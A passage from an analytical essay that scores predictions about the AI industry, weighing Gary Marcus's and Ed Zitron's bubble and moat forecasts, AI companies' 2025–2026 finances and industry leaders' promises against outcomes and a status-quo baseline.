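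Habit is probably the main reason consumers stay with one company. Subscribers who stuck with ChatGPT's default model instead of trying o3 were unlikely to switch companies over a few points on a benchmark. Google also benefits from being able to put Gemini in its search engine and on Android phones.

Switching AI models takes work for businesses. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst's note for investors, puts Claude Code's share of the corporate market for AI coding at 54%. Companies have built it into the systems that test and release their software and into their compliance rules, and replacing the model does not undo that integration. The note estimates that leads on benchmarks have a half-life of six to twelve months and says that switching costs do not fade in the same way.

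Computing capacity is another barrier. A small company that matched the best model would still lack the chips to serve hundreds of millions of people. Even the leading companies ran short of capacity. Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026) describes Anthropic's customers facing tighter usage limits and outages in the spring of 2026, while OpenAI tried to win over those who were frustrated.

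The software around a model matters too. Cloutier and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 outscored Claude Opus 4.5 on their tests of agents but was less pleasant to use, because Anthropic had put more effort into the program through which the model reads files and runs commands. By August 2026 the open-weight Kimi K3 could outscore Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the same tests, but the team still preferred Fable for daily work. They attribute this mismatch partly to the benchmarks, which are an imperfect substitute for real work. If so, some of what looks like a commercial advantage is a technical one that the tests miss.

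Skeptics can answer that these barriers have not held very well. OpenAI had the most famous product in the industry, yet Marcus could fairly write at the end of 2025 that it had "lost a lot of its lead". Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites data from the payments company Ramp showing that in April 2026 Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time. Anthropic could lose those customers in the same way. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating".

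The lead changed hands, but only within a small group of companies. On the Epoch AI scores, OpenAI had the top model on about 80% of the days between the release of o3 and the end of 2025, though often by a tiny margin. The newsletter Interconnects counts only four substantive sellers of closed models, but many of open ones. Its explanation is that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so the open ones are always catching up.

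Customers also pay extra for the best models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on a widely used index and cost 60% as much. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, favors open models and so presents this as a reason to switch to them, but the same figures also mean that the leader could charge two-thirds more for a three-point lead.

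A short lead over open models can be worth a lot if a company keeps renewing it. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic released a new model every 51 days on average in the most recent period. If an open model needs four months to catch up with one of these models, two newer ones have usually come out by then. Azhar (2026) found in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from models no more than six months old. This suggests that customers mostly pay for the newest models and that the income from each one falls quickly.

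Marcus's forecast about the *technical* moat was therefore correct, and he was careful to include that word in 2025. The leading companies could still charge more than their rivals.

### The position in late 2026

In late 2026, the best open-weight models were still months behind the best closed ones. On 3 December, Raschka put the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, but the lag grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

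| Source | What it measures | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open model | 3 months |

The October figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open model on that test was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The gap AISI measures has narrowed from the six to ten months it found through most of 2025, while Epoch AI's general average has risen slightly since then, from three months to four. Together, these figures show no clear trend, but none suggests a lasting technical lead.

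The finances changed much more. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier. Its adjusted operating profit was $1.62 billion, a margin of 10%. That figure leaves out the cost of paying employees in shares and the revaluation of convertible notes that accounts for most of an official loss of $80 billion. But the business brought in $3.45 billion more cash than it spent. Anthropic earned a little under 70 cents for each dollar of computing costs in the last quarter of 2025, and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

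Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers in the first half of the year, and its revenue was almost seven times that. If models were interchangeable, competition would have pushed that ratio much closer to one. Anthropic spent another $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models. Most of the money it made by having a better model therefore went into making the next one, as one would expect if a lead lasts only a few months.

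Anthropic's revenue growth then slowed, from more than 100% in the second quarter to 45% in the third. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, with an adjusted margin of 11%, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz thinks growth slowed mainly because Anthropic's models had become less attractive relative to its rivals', especially OpenAI's. If he is right, habits and switching costs only partly protect a company whose models fall behind.

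A profit of nearly $2 billion in one quarter is hard to call "nonexistent", and whether it is "modest" for a company this size is debatable. The profit is also fragile, because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by usage, and Kahn reports that many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may have to lower its prices. If it had charged 10% less in the first half of 2026 and sold the same amount, its adjusted profit would have disappeared.

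## Predictions that AI companies would fail

In the summer of 2024, Marcus wrote that the AI bubble would collapse within weeks, and Zitron argued that OpenAI could last only a few more years without breakthroughs he thought very unlikely. Readers who trusted either of them would not have expected Anthropic to be making money two years later. These were probably their boldest forecasts, and they mattered most to anyone with savings or a job in the industry.

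### Marcus and the bursting bubble

Marcus's early predictions were cautious. In a 2023 essay on the website of the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, he wrote that OpenAI could have trouble living up to its $29 billion valuation. He thought rival startups worth a few billion dollars might eventually collapse if their revenue stayed small, and that the bubble could easily burst if nobody solved hallucinations. His comparison of OpenAI with WeWork was just as hedged, so it cannot be scored.

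Marcus compared OpenAI to WeWork again in the summer of 2024, in a passage that Carrigan (2024) quotes in *Will OpenAI go the way of WeWork?* He pointed to OpenAI's huge losses, its staff costs, an apparent morale problem and the competitors catching up with it, including Meta, which was giving away similar technology. Carrigan thought the comparison overstated because OpenAI had a remarkable product, unlike WeWork, which offered office space, but he found the financial argument hard to dismiss.

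By then Marcus was hedging less. At the end of July 2024, after a week of bad business news that included a canceled deal and a project abandoned by Meta, Marcus (2024) wrote an obituary for the AI bubble, dating it from November 2022 to July 2024. In *Why the collapse of the Generative AI bubble may be imminent* (2024), which Mind Matters (2024) dates to 3 August, he said he had just sent *WIRED* an essay predicting a collapse in 2025. He wished he hadn't, because he now thought the collapse would come "days or weeks from now, not months". Later in the post he was slightly less sure, calling it likely before the end of the year.

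Marcus used "collapse" to mean that investors might stop putting in money at the same rate, and that companies worth billions might fold or be stripped for parts. He did not mean that generative AI would disappear.

Two months later, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Investors put even more into AI companies in 2025, so the forecast was wrong for all three of its deadlines: a few weeks, the end of 2024, and, in the *WIRED* draft, the end of 2025.

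In January 2025 Marcus admitted that he had been "flat out wrong about investors". He deserves credit for an admission few forecasters make, but the rest of it was milder than his forecast. He wrote that he had not been sure OpenAI would get another big funding round, and did not mention predicting that the whole bubble would last only a few more weeks.

He went back to hedging in his later statements about a crash. In a November 2024 post that Mind Matters quotes, he wrote that the financial bubble "may burst quickly" once people realized that language models would become a commodity. *GenAI's day of reckoning may have come*, which he wrote when Nvidia's shares were down almost 18% for the year, gives reasons to think that the bubble may have started to deflate. After GPT-5 came out, he wrote *Is this the moment when the Generative AI bubble finally deflates?* and answered that it was hard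 to say. None of these statements could have been proved false. The only later statement that could be scored was the one about falling valuations in 2025, and it was *wrong*.

### Why Zitron expected OpenAI to run out of money

Zitron based his predictions more on the companies' finances. His July 2024 essay is best known for its five conditions for OpenAI's survival, which are too vague to score as a set, but he also made several more definite forecasts later in the essay.

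| Zitron's forecast, July 2024 | Evidence at the end of 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI will raise another huge, "industry-defining" round | It raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 | right |
| It is "very, very unlikely" to do so several times | It agreed a $40 billion round in March 2025 | wrong |
| A race to the bottom on price will significantly hamper its revenue growth | Annualized revenue passed $20 billion, against his estimate of $3.5–4.5 billion for 2024 | wrong |
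| To reach the $10 billion a year it needs, it would have to replace entire chunks of the labor force | It passed $10 billion while US unemployment stayed below 5% | wrong |

Zitron later said that he had predicted the October 2024 round, and the first row supports his claim. The five conditions alone establish only that he thought OpenAI needed the money. The prediction was not obvious, since Marcus had doubted that OpenAI would get such a round.

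The second row was the costly one. If "very, very unlikely" means about 5%, its squared error is 0.90.

Some readers took the essay as a firmer prediction than it was. An October 2024 MetaFilter post, *It's only making a few people money, and they're mostly bad*, summarized Zitron's work as showing that OpenAI could not survive more than a couple of years. Zitron had said that OpenAI's collapse was not certain, though he had also called the company untenable in its current form.

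### The subprime AI crisis

In September 2024 Zitron described how a collapse could spread from OpenAI to the rest of the industry. He named the process after the mortgage crisis of 2008, when many American homeowners had taken out loans with low introductory rates that later rose beyond what they could pay. Zitron, in *The Subprime AI Crisis*, sets out roughly this sequence:

1. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models for less than it costs to run them, so their losses grow with use. Cloud companies and investors cover the difference.
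2. Thousands of other companies build products on these models and get used to the low prices.
3. The losses become too large to cover, and prices rise. Zitron guessed that prices close to the true cost would be 10 to 100 times higher, though he said that nobody could know without the actual numbers.
4. Customers leave. Many businesses were only trying AI out, and even loyal ones could not justify the new prices, according to a passage that Gerald Bostock (2024) quoted on MetaFilter.
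5. Revenue falls, the losses get worse, and investors stop paying for them.

If an AI company spends more to produce each answer than the customer pays for it, growth makes its losses worse. But if the company makes money on each answer and reports a loss because it spends even more on research and new models, growth helps it.

Zitron's own figures for 2024 don't support his guess about prices. He put OpenAI's costs at about $4 billion for the servers that ran its models, $3 billion for training and $1.5 billion for staff, a total of $8.5 billion. His lowest estimate of its revenue was $3.5 billion. Prices about 2.4 times as high would have covered all these costs, including research, if no customers had left.

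He also wrote that Microsoft charged OpenAI $1.30 an hour for a chip that cost other customers up to $4. If OpenAI had received no such discount for running or training its models, the total would have been about $23 billion. That is still less than seven times OpenAI's revenue, while the low end of Zitron's range was ten times.

The crisis had not come by the cutoff at the end of 2025, so the forecast is *wrong* as of that date. Prices for a given quality of model had fallen steeply. Anthropic was selling much more than in 2024 but losing far less per dollar of revenue, which would be unlikely if every sale added to its losses.

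The essay also contains one of Zitron's few dated forecasts, that Wall Street would begin punishing the big technology companies for their AI spending by the first quarter of 2025 at the latest, and would treat them far more harshly than Nvidia. Shares in Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon did fall by more than 10% that quarter, though investors were also worried about tariffs. Nvidia's shares fell further, and all four companies ended the year worth more than when it began. The forecast is *partly right*, because the shares fell when he predicted, but the decline was shorter and less selective than he expected.

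In the opening of a July 2025 essay for haters of the AI boom, Zitron called the bubble "deeply unstable, built on vibes and blind faith". He didn't say there when it would collapse, and an unstable bubble can last a long time, so the statement cannot be judged right or wrong.

### Money raised and companies lost

Investors went on paying for the losses, at prices that rose quickly.

| Valuation | OpenAI | Anthropic |
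|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | $80 billion | about $18 billion |
| March 2025 | $300 billion | $61.5 billion |
| September–October 2025 | $500 billion | $183 billion |

OpenAI's valuation rose about sixfold in less than two years, and Anthropic's rose about tenfold. Both companies were losing billions of dollars throughout, much as Marcus and Zitron said. But the two writers wrongly assumed that investors would soon refuse to fund such losses.

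Marcus told AFP in 2025, "Sam's not getting money anymore from the Silicon Valley establishment." AFP reported that Altman had turned to the Japanese investor SoftBank and to funds in the Middle East. Zitron had expected a similar change in OpenAI's funding a year earlier. OpenAI kept finding investors, although a company that has to search more and more widely for them may well be in trouble.

Smaller companies did disappear. In his January 2025 review, Marcus counted at least three AI companies that had been "quasi-acquired" with little profit for their investors. He gave no names, but Inflection, Adept and Character.AI fit the description. In 2024, Microsoft hired Inflection's leaders, Amazon hired Adept's and Google hired Character.AI's, and each paid to license the smaller company's technology. Humane, which made a wearable AI assistant, sold most of its assets to HP for $116 million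 in February 2025. Builder.ai, a British startup once valued at more than $1 billion, entered insolvency proceedings that May.

Marcus had therefore identified the right group in his 2023 essay, startups with little revenue that were worth a few billion dollars or less. He wrote only that they "might well eventually collapse", which is too vague to judge right or wrong. Startups fail even in healthy industries, so a handful of failures is weak evidence of a bubble. No company close to the size of OpenAI or Anthropic failed by the end of 2025.

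### Luu's audit of Zitron

Luu started his audit after seeing a Reddit post that listed Zitron's failed predictions. He could not tell whether the post's writer, an AI enthusiast, had chosen them fairly, so he decided to read Zitron himself. For an earlier review of famous futurists, Luu had read entire books and stopped only when a writer began to repeat himself. He thought Zitron repeats himself so much that, under the same rule, he would have stopped after a few predictions.

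Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without asking for good or bad ones, and read or skimmed the posts it linked to. He removed a prediction if he thought ChatGPT had misread the post, and most of those would have counted against Zitron. He also removed predictions that nothing could refute or that were almost certain to come true. He did not score predictions that were not yet due or false statements about the present. According to Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?*, the list runs to November 2025. Luu found that most of Zitron's predictions after that date were either untestable or still open.

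He concluded that Zitron had been wrong about roughly everything, in his reasoning as well as in his predictions.

Luu's main example is a talk from November 2024. Zitron said there that big technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, no longer knew how to grow and would push AI into everything out of desperation. His remark that Meta was dying came from the same talk. These are mostly statements about the present, but they imply that growth was about to falter. Luu compared them with the companies' results:

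| | Revenue in 2025 | Revenue growth in 2025 | Operating profit growth in 2025 | Revenue growth, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $201 billion | 22% | 20% | 30% |
| Alphabet (Google) | $403 billion | 15% | 15% | 23% |
| Microsoft | $305 billion | 17% | 21% | 18% |

Growth sped up at all three companies in the first half of 2026, though Meta's profit grew by 10%, a third as fast as its sales, because its costs rose.

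Luu also objected to Zitron's evidence. To show that Facebook was losing users, Zitron apparently relied on an estimate from the web-tracking firm Similarweb, although Meta's own figures showed increasing use. Zitron also blamed one Google executive for making the company's search engine worse. Luu, who worked at Google in 2013, agreed that search has problems. But he recalled a colleague explaining how the company would slowly make ads look more like search results, because each small step brought in more money. Making a product worse can increase revenue for years, so complaints about quality are poor evidence that revenue will fall.

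The clearest failed prediction is Zitron's about Gemini. He ridiculed Google's target of 500 million users by the end of 2025, and Gemini reached 750 million. His forecast also conflicts with his November 2024 talk. Dennis Snell, one of the readers who helped Luu, pointed out that a company desperate enough to put AI everywhere could raise its user count as high as it liked.

Zitron wrote that Cursor, a popular AI coding tool, had no realistic buyer, and implied that it could not sell even for $10 billion. It sold for $60 billion in 2026. Because Cursor was still independent at the end of 2025, his claim was *right* at that point under the rule for undated forecasts, but the sale proved it badly wrong. In February 2026, before the sale, Zitron wrote in *The Hater's Guide to Anthropic* that several sources had told him Cursor was spending more than its entire revenue on access to other companies'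 models. If his sources were correct, he understood Cursor's costs but misjudged what someone would pay for it, the same mistake that he and Marcus made about OpenAI.

The audit has obvious weaknesses. Luu is openly hostile to Zitron, calling his work nonsense, suspecting him of faking his anger and comparing his supporters to the followers of demagogues. He admits that reading many bad arguments in a row makes him careless, and that a team of people scoring the predictions independently would do better. ChatGPT's list of predictions was neither complete nor a random sample, and nobody knows how the model chose them. ChatGPT and Claude checked the finished post and found minor errors, which Luu fixed before publishing. A reader later caught an error about GPT-4.5, which Luu corrected.

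Luu's exclusions may also have made Zitron's record look worse. Luu had good reason to leave out the statement that OpenAI would either collapse or raise money, but Zitron also plainly forecast a huge new funding round in the July 2024 essay, and he was right.

There is little sign that Luu was trying to defend the industry. He received several messages claiming that he works for Nvidia, which he doesn't. He says that he owns AI companies mainly through index funds, along with a few investments in young startups, and that he once failed a phone interview at an AI lab. He has been just as hard on futurists who promised too much, and he gave the programmer Steve Yegge a good score. The forecasts that can be checked in Zitron's own posts also mostly support Luu. Three of the four in the July 2024 essay were wrong, and so was the forecast of a subprime crisis at the end of 2025.

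### The missing days in Anthropic's revenue

Many readers trust Zitron because he appears to have done the arithmetic. In March 2026 he used arithmetic to argue that Anthropic's revenue figures could not all be true.

Anthropic put its annualized revenue at $14 billion on 12 February, and its chief executive put it at $19 billion in early March. But on 9 March its finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a court that the company's revenue had exceeded $5 billion "to date". In *The Beginning Of History*, Zitron calculated that Anthropic must have taken in about $2 billion in January and February. That left about $3 billion for all the time before 2026, although the press had reported $4.5 billion for 2025. He concluded that somebody had misled the reporters.

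Zitron also estimated the 2025 figure himself by dividing each annualized figure Anthropic had announced by 12 to get a month's revenue, then adding up the months. He got $3.6 billion, which seemed to confirm that something was wrong.

Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI* and has a master's degree in computer science, looked at the spreadsheet. As Luu reports, Lee found that Zitron had:

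- left out 1–10 February
- counted 1–10 March twice
- treated the two months from 21 August to 21 October as one
- left out the days from 21 October to 1 November

Another commenter noticed that the spreadsheet included the date 30 February. The missing month in early autumn alone was worth about half a billion dollars. Lee found that the numbers worked out once he fixed the dates.

flyingpenguin's *Where's Ed*, which defends Zitron, lists Anthropic's announcements and the monthly revenue they imply, from $83 million in January 2025 to $750 million in December. If revenue rose evenly between announcements, the total for the year was about $4.6 billion. Anthropic later reported 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion in its draft prospectus.

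Rao's $5 billion figure fits too. According to a Reuters report that latinodev quoted on Hacker News, a person familiar with the matter said the figure covered 2023 through December 2025. Revenue from 2025 plus the roughly $0.4 billion from 2024 comes to almost exactly $5 billion.

Zitron had some reason to be suspicious. "To date" in a March document does seem to include February. Annualized revenue is also easy to manipulate, as Zitron had warned in 2025, because a company can choose a flattering 30 days and multiply to get a yearly figure. Fortune (2026) reported on a memo in which Denise Dresser, revenue chief of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, also complained that Anthropic's annualized figure was about $8 billion too high. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), the accounting professor Francine McKenna explains that Anthropic counts the full price of certain sales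 made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only the part it keeps from some partner sales. She doesn't think either method is necessarily wrong.

But Zitron presented his suspicion as a finding, and simianwords says that he refused to correct the calculation. In May 2026 he objected again, in *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle*, that the company's numbers did not add up. Anthropic had reported revenue of $4.8 billion for the first quarter and projected $10.9 billion for the second, a total of $15.7 billion. The prospectus put revenue for the half-year at $16.3 billion.

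### Early or wrong

Zitron has said little publicly about specific predictions he got wrong. When *Vanity Fair* asked him about his wrong predictions since 2024, he replied, according to Pixel Envy, that he had learned a lot in those two years. In the post where he stopped putting dates on his forecasts, he wrote that he stood by his earlier prediction but found it more useful to describe what the bubble's bursting would involve.

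Zitron's supporters usually say that he is early, not wrong. In the discussion of simianwords' list, one commenter argued that his analysis matters and his predictions don't, because nobody can time the end of a bubble. Timing a bubble reliably is indeed impossible, and professional investors lose fortunes trying. Forecasters should therefore give a probability and a range of dates, but a forecast should still count as wrong if its date passes without the predicted event.

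The chance that a crash prediction comes true depends heavily on its deadline. Suppose a boom has a 10% chance of ending in any given year, and everyone knows it. Someone who predicts a crash this year has a 10% chance of being right. Someone who predicts a crash within ten years has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and someone who gives no date will almost certainly be right eventually. None of them knows more than the others, so when a prediction without a deadline comes true, it doesn't show that the forecaster had any special insight.

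Acting on a forecast too early can also cost money. Tech Jack Solutions gives Anthropic a valuation of $965 billion around May 2026. If that fell by 80%, the company would be worth $193 billion, still more than the valuation at which investors bought shares in September 2025. Those investors, who bought about a year after Marcus's August 2024 post, would not have lost money if they held their shares through the crash, even though a fall that severe would look like a complete vindication of the skeptics.

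A prediction should be judged on its reasons as well as its date. The Argument observes that Zitron has repeatedly said the AI boom had peaked, and that his conclusion has stayed the same while his arguments have changed. In 2024 he expected customers to find AI useless and too expensive. In March 2026 he argued that the war in Iran would push up oil prices and interest rates and make it harder to borrow money for data centers. That was possible, but a crash caused by the war would not have shown that his 2024 argument was right.

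Luu compares Zitron with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who in 1968 predicted mass famine. The famines did not come by the dates Ehrlich gave, but in 2015 he said that his language would now be "even more apocalyptic". The comparison is harsh, since Zitron has two years of missed forecasts and Ehrlich had fifty. Zitron is also much more likely than Ehrlich was to see some version of his prediction come true, because economic booms do end, often badly.

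### The position in December 2026

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has failed. Mentat's *The number that outran the news* reports that Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion, well under half of what it was worth by May. Willison (2026) put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $47 billion in May and wondered whether Zitron, who had been extremely skeptical of a $30 billion revenue figure, would reconsider.

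Zitron doesn't seem to have changed his mind much. In the *Vanity Fair* interview, he guessed that language models, without what he called the "insane financialization", are probably a $30-billion-a-year industry. Anthropic alone took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. His qualification makes the guess hard to refute, because he can attribute any amount of revenue to financialization, but the guess is far below his own estimate in July that the industry's revenue for the year had reached about $100 billion.

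His subprime argument has done better in 2026 than before. In the spring he declared that the crisis had arrived, in a post summarized by daily.dev's *The Subprime AI Crisis Is Here*, and cited worse terms for Anthropic's subscribers. In July, in *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble 3.0*, he wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had switched business customers to usage-based pricing early in the year. Several of those customers used up their annual budgets within a few months, and companies began to cap their spending. This is close to steps 3 and 4 of his sequence, since customers faced something nearer the true cost and some cut back.

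The predicted fall in revenue has not happened. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, but its revenue still rose and it made a profit. The company now has to show that it can keep cost-conscious customers.

Some of the money behind the boom is also borrowed. In March, Zitron reported that SoftBank was trying to borrow $40 billion to pay for its $30 billion share of OpenAI's latest funding round, which was supposed to total $110 billion and was not yet complete. SoftBank already had to refinance about $41.5 billion of debt within roughly nine months. If lenders become nervous, it may not be able to pay for another round.

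OpenAI has started to cut spending. The Information (2026) reported in March that the company was shutting down the Sora video app. One commenter took this as proof that Zitron had been right about AI video, at least as a business.

People who were not skeptics also thought AI was in a bubble. Altman agreed in August 2025 that investors were overexcited. In *'It's almost tragic'*, Lichtenberg (2025) presented his remarks as support for Marcus, along with an MIT survey reporting that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* quotes Altman as saying that someone will "lose a phenomenal amount of money" and that nobody knows who. Unlike Altman, Marcus and Zitron named OpenAI as a likely loser and expected the losses soon.

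By November 2026, shares in many AI-related companies had fallen sharply, and Marcus thought the bubble had finally popped. The fall could also reduce the reported earnings of the largest technology companies. DSHR's Blog (2026) quotes an analysis of the first quarter of 2026, when Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia reported $69.2 billion of gains from outside their ordinary business. Most of this was a paper increase in the value of investments they could not easily sell, and it raised the combined earnings of the S&P 500 companies by about 12%. Alphabet and Amazon are major investors in Anthropic. If the valuations of AI startups fall, the accounting rule behind these gains will require companies that own stakes in the startups to report losses.

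## Comparing the skeptics with other forecasters

Marcus scored 85% on his list of predictions for 2025. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry that ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, scores 57% by its own count. The two sets of predictions differ a lot in difficulty, so the higher score does not make Marcus the better forecaster. Someone who predicts every day that no big earthquake will strike Tokyo will almost always be right without knowing anything about earthquakes.

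In 2022, 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests) entered a tournament about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions that have come due so far. Individual participants did no better on them than if they had simply assumed that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

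On the questions about AI, though, the participants were too cautious. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. So whether "nothing much will change" is a good forecast depends on the question.

### Continuation and change in Marcus's list

In some of his 25 items, Marcus predicted that a condition or trend would last, and in others that something new would happen. The wording usually makes clear which kind of forecast an item is, and 14 of the items contain the word "continue".

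By this test, 20 items are forecasts of continuation and three are forecasts of change: falling valuations, a much more prominent role for neurosymbolic AI, and a large cyberattack. Items 4 and 18 combine the two. In them, Marcus expected the US to keep regulating AI very little and technical moats to remain elusive, but he also expected Europe to gain influence over regulation and some European models to catch up.

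| Type of forecast | Items | Right | Partly right | Wrong | Cannot be scored | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 19 of 20 |
| Both | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 2 |
| Change | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 of 2 |

All 18 fully correct forecasts were predictions that an existing situation would continue. In both mixed forecasts, Marcus was wrong about the change he expected in Europe.

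Four items are a small sample, but the pattern is unlikely to be luck. Six of the 24 scorable items were not fully right. If the type of forecast made no difference, the chance that all four items involving change would be among those six is about 1 in 700. This makes the pattern look somewhat stronger than it is, because the mixed items had more ways to fail and the items were sorted after their outcomes were known. Some of the sorting is also debatable. Rising power use, which Marcus predicted correctly, counts as continuation because it was already rising, but it could also be called a change.

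Marcus seems to have known which forecasts were harder. He put four of the five that involve change in his medium or low tier.

A commenter on Marcus's newsletter made a related point by rewriting the list in the voice of an AI enthusiast. In that version, AGI "could arrive as soon as 2026!" and a single system could solve up to four of the Marcus-Brundage tasks in 2025. Nothing that happened in 2025 contradicts these statements or the originals, so the year's events are not much evidence for either the skeptic's list or the enthusiast's.

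### Marcus against someone who expected no change

Suppose someone had answered every item on Marcus's list the day he published it, assuming that 2025 would be like 2024. They would have agreed with him on the 20 forecasts of continuation and earned the same 19 points. They would have disagreed with him on the other four items that can be scored and earned whatever share of each point he did not, for a total of 2.5 points on those items compared with his 1.5.

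The status-quo forecaster scored 21.5 out of 24 in total (90%), and Marcus scored 20.5 (85%). The whole difference comes from the forecast about valuations.

Brier scores give a more mixed result, assuming that the status-quo forecaster gives 90% to each of the 20 forecasts that the status quo would continue and 10% to each of the other four, and that Marcus's tiers mean 90%, 65% and 30%.

| Treatment of *partly right* | Marcus | Status-quo forecaster |
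|---|---|---|
| Counts as a failure | 0.161 | 0.077 |
| Counts as a success | 0.086 | 0.110 |

Marcus does clearly worse on the strict count and slightly better on the generous one. The ranking on each count stays the same if his confidence tiers are taken to mean 99%, 75% and 50%.

Marcus did about as well as someone who expected nothing to change. That is no reason to think he reasoned badly, because a forecaster who believes next year will resemble this one should say so. But his predictions match the no-change rule on 20 of the 24 items, so the list was unlikely to show whether he could predict better than the rule.

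### What industry leaders had promised

Marcus's supporters can object that it was bold to predict things would continue as they were when the most powerful people in the industry were promising upheaval. Three of those industry leaders' forecasts had deadlines in 2025, including the one by Musk that Marcus meant his list to answer.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk: AI smarter than any one human | April 2024 | around the end of 2025 | wrong |
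| Altman: the first agents may join the workforce and change what companies produce | January 2025 | end of 2025 | partly right |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | March 2025 | September 2025 | wrong |

Musk made his forecast in an interview with Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, quotes him as saying "probably around the end of next year". BusinessLIVE (2024) quotes a looser version from the same interview, "probably next year, within two years", which puts the deadline in the spring of 2026. The second version is also a prediction of something harder, AI smarter than the smartest human.

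According to Fortune (2025), Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months. Taylor rated the first prediction "false in the relevant sense" and noted that the number of lines is the wrong measure. A programmer who accepts hundreds of suggested lines and then spends a day fixing them has not handed over 90% of the work. The second prediction was hedged and came due in March 2026, after the cutoff.

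Amodei has since told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That margin is several times longer than the three to six months he gave for code, though it may be fair for a forecast covering a decade.

Altman's forecast is the hardest to score. Newport concluded that it had failed, which was true of office work in general. But Altman wrote only about the first agents, and coding agents did take on long programming jobs in 2025. Scoring the forecast *partly right* is generous, since most companies' output did not change much.

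These forecasts also changed as other people repeated them. *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026), a podcast page from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, lists all three and correctly notes that the industry's leaders had been far too optimistic. But it gives Amodei until the end of the year, three months longer than he gave himself, and makes Altman's forecast bolder by turning his agents into "fully autonomous AIs". Skeptics' statements get altered too. Zitron's critics left out the fundraising half of his statement about OpenAI.

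A reader who had believed Musk and Altman would have learned a lot from Marcus's list. Several of his continuation forecasts contradicted specific promises by prominent people. Suleyman had said that hallucinations would be largely gone by 2025, and Marcus contrasted his forecast about radiologists with a 2016 prediction by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Marcus also forecast that copyright lawsuits would continue and that OpenAI would keep announcing products early, but it is hard to think of anyone who expected otherwise.

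Musk was also an easy forecaster to beat, because hardly any informed group thought that AGI was likely in 2025. Taylor points out that people who make notable predictions about the near future tend to expect AI to be impressive, so a collection of such predictions will look too optimistic even if most informed people were more cautious. Around the time Marcus published his list, AI Digest asked people to forecast the same year. Respondents were unusually bullish about AI, but only half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

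### The market price for GPT-5

Prediction market prices show that Marcus went against informed opinion in one of his forecasts that things would continue as they were. In January 2024, a market gave a 76% chance that GPT-5 would arrive before 2025. On 10 March, Marcus predicted that there would be no GPT-5 that year, or a disappointing one.

The same forecast would have deserved much less credit a few months later. By September, traders in Manifold's market *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model expected to be called GPT-5?* put the chance at 23%, and by late November traders in another Manifold market put it at 7%.

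| Date | Market's chance of GPT-5 before 2025 | Market's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 76% | 0.58 |
| September 2024 | 23% | 0.05 |
| Late November 2024 | 7% | 0.005 |

A forecast of 10% in January would have had a squared error of 0.01 and beaten the market by 0.57, while the same forecast in late November would have done slightly worse than the market. An auditor who has such prices can therefore score forecasters by how much they improved on the market at the time, so that they get no credit for easy forecasts that only match the market price.

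Simply assuming that GPT-5 would take as long to arrive as GPT-4 had was also more accurate than the crowd's median forecast. GPT-4 came almost 34 months after GPT-3, and the same gap would put GPT-5 around the end of 2025. At the start of 2024, the crowd's median forecast was September 2024. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so the simple rule was off by about five months and the crowd by about eleven.

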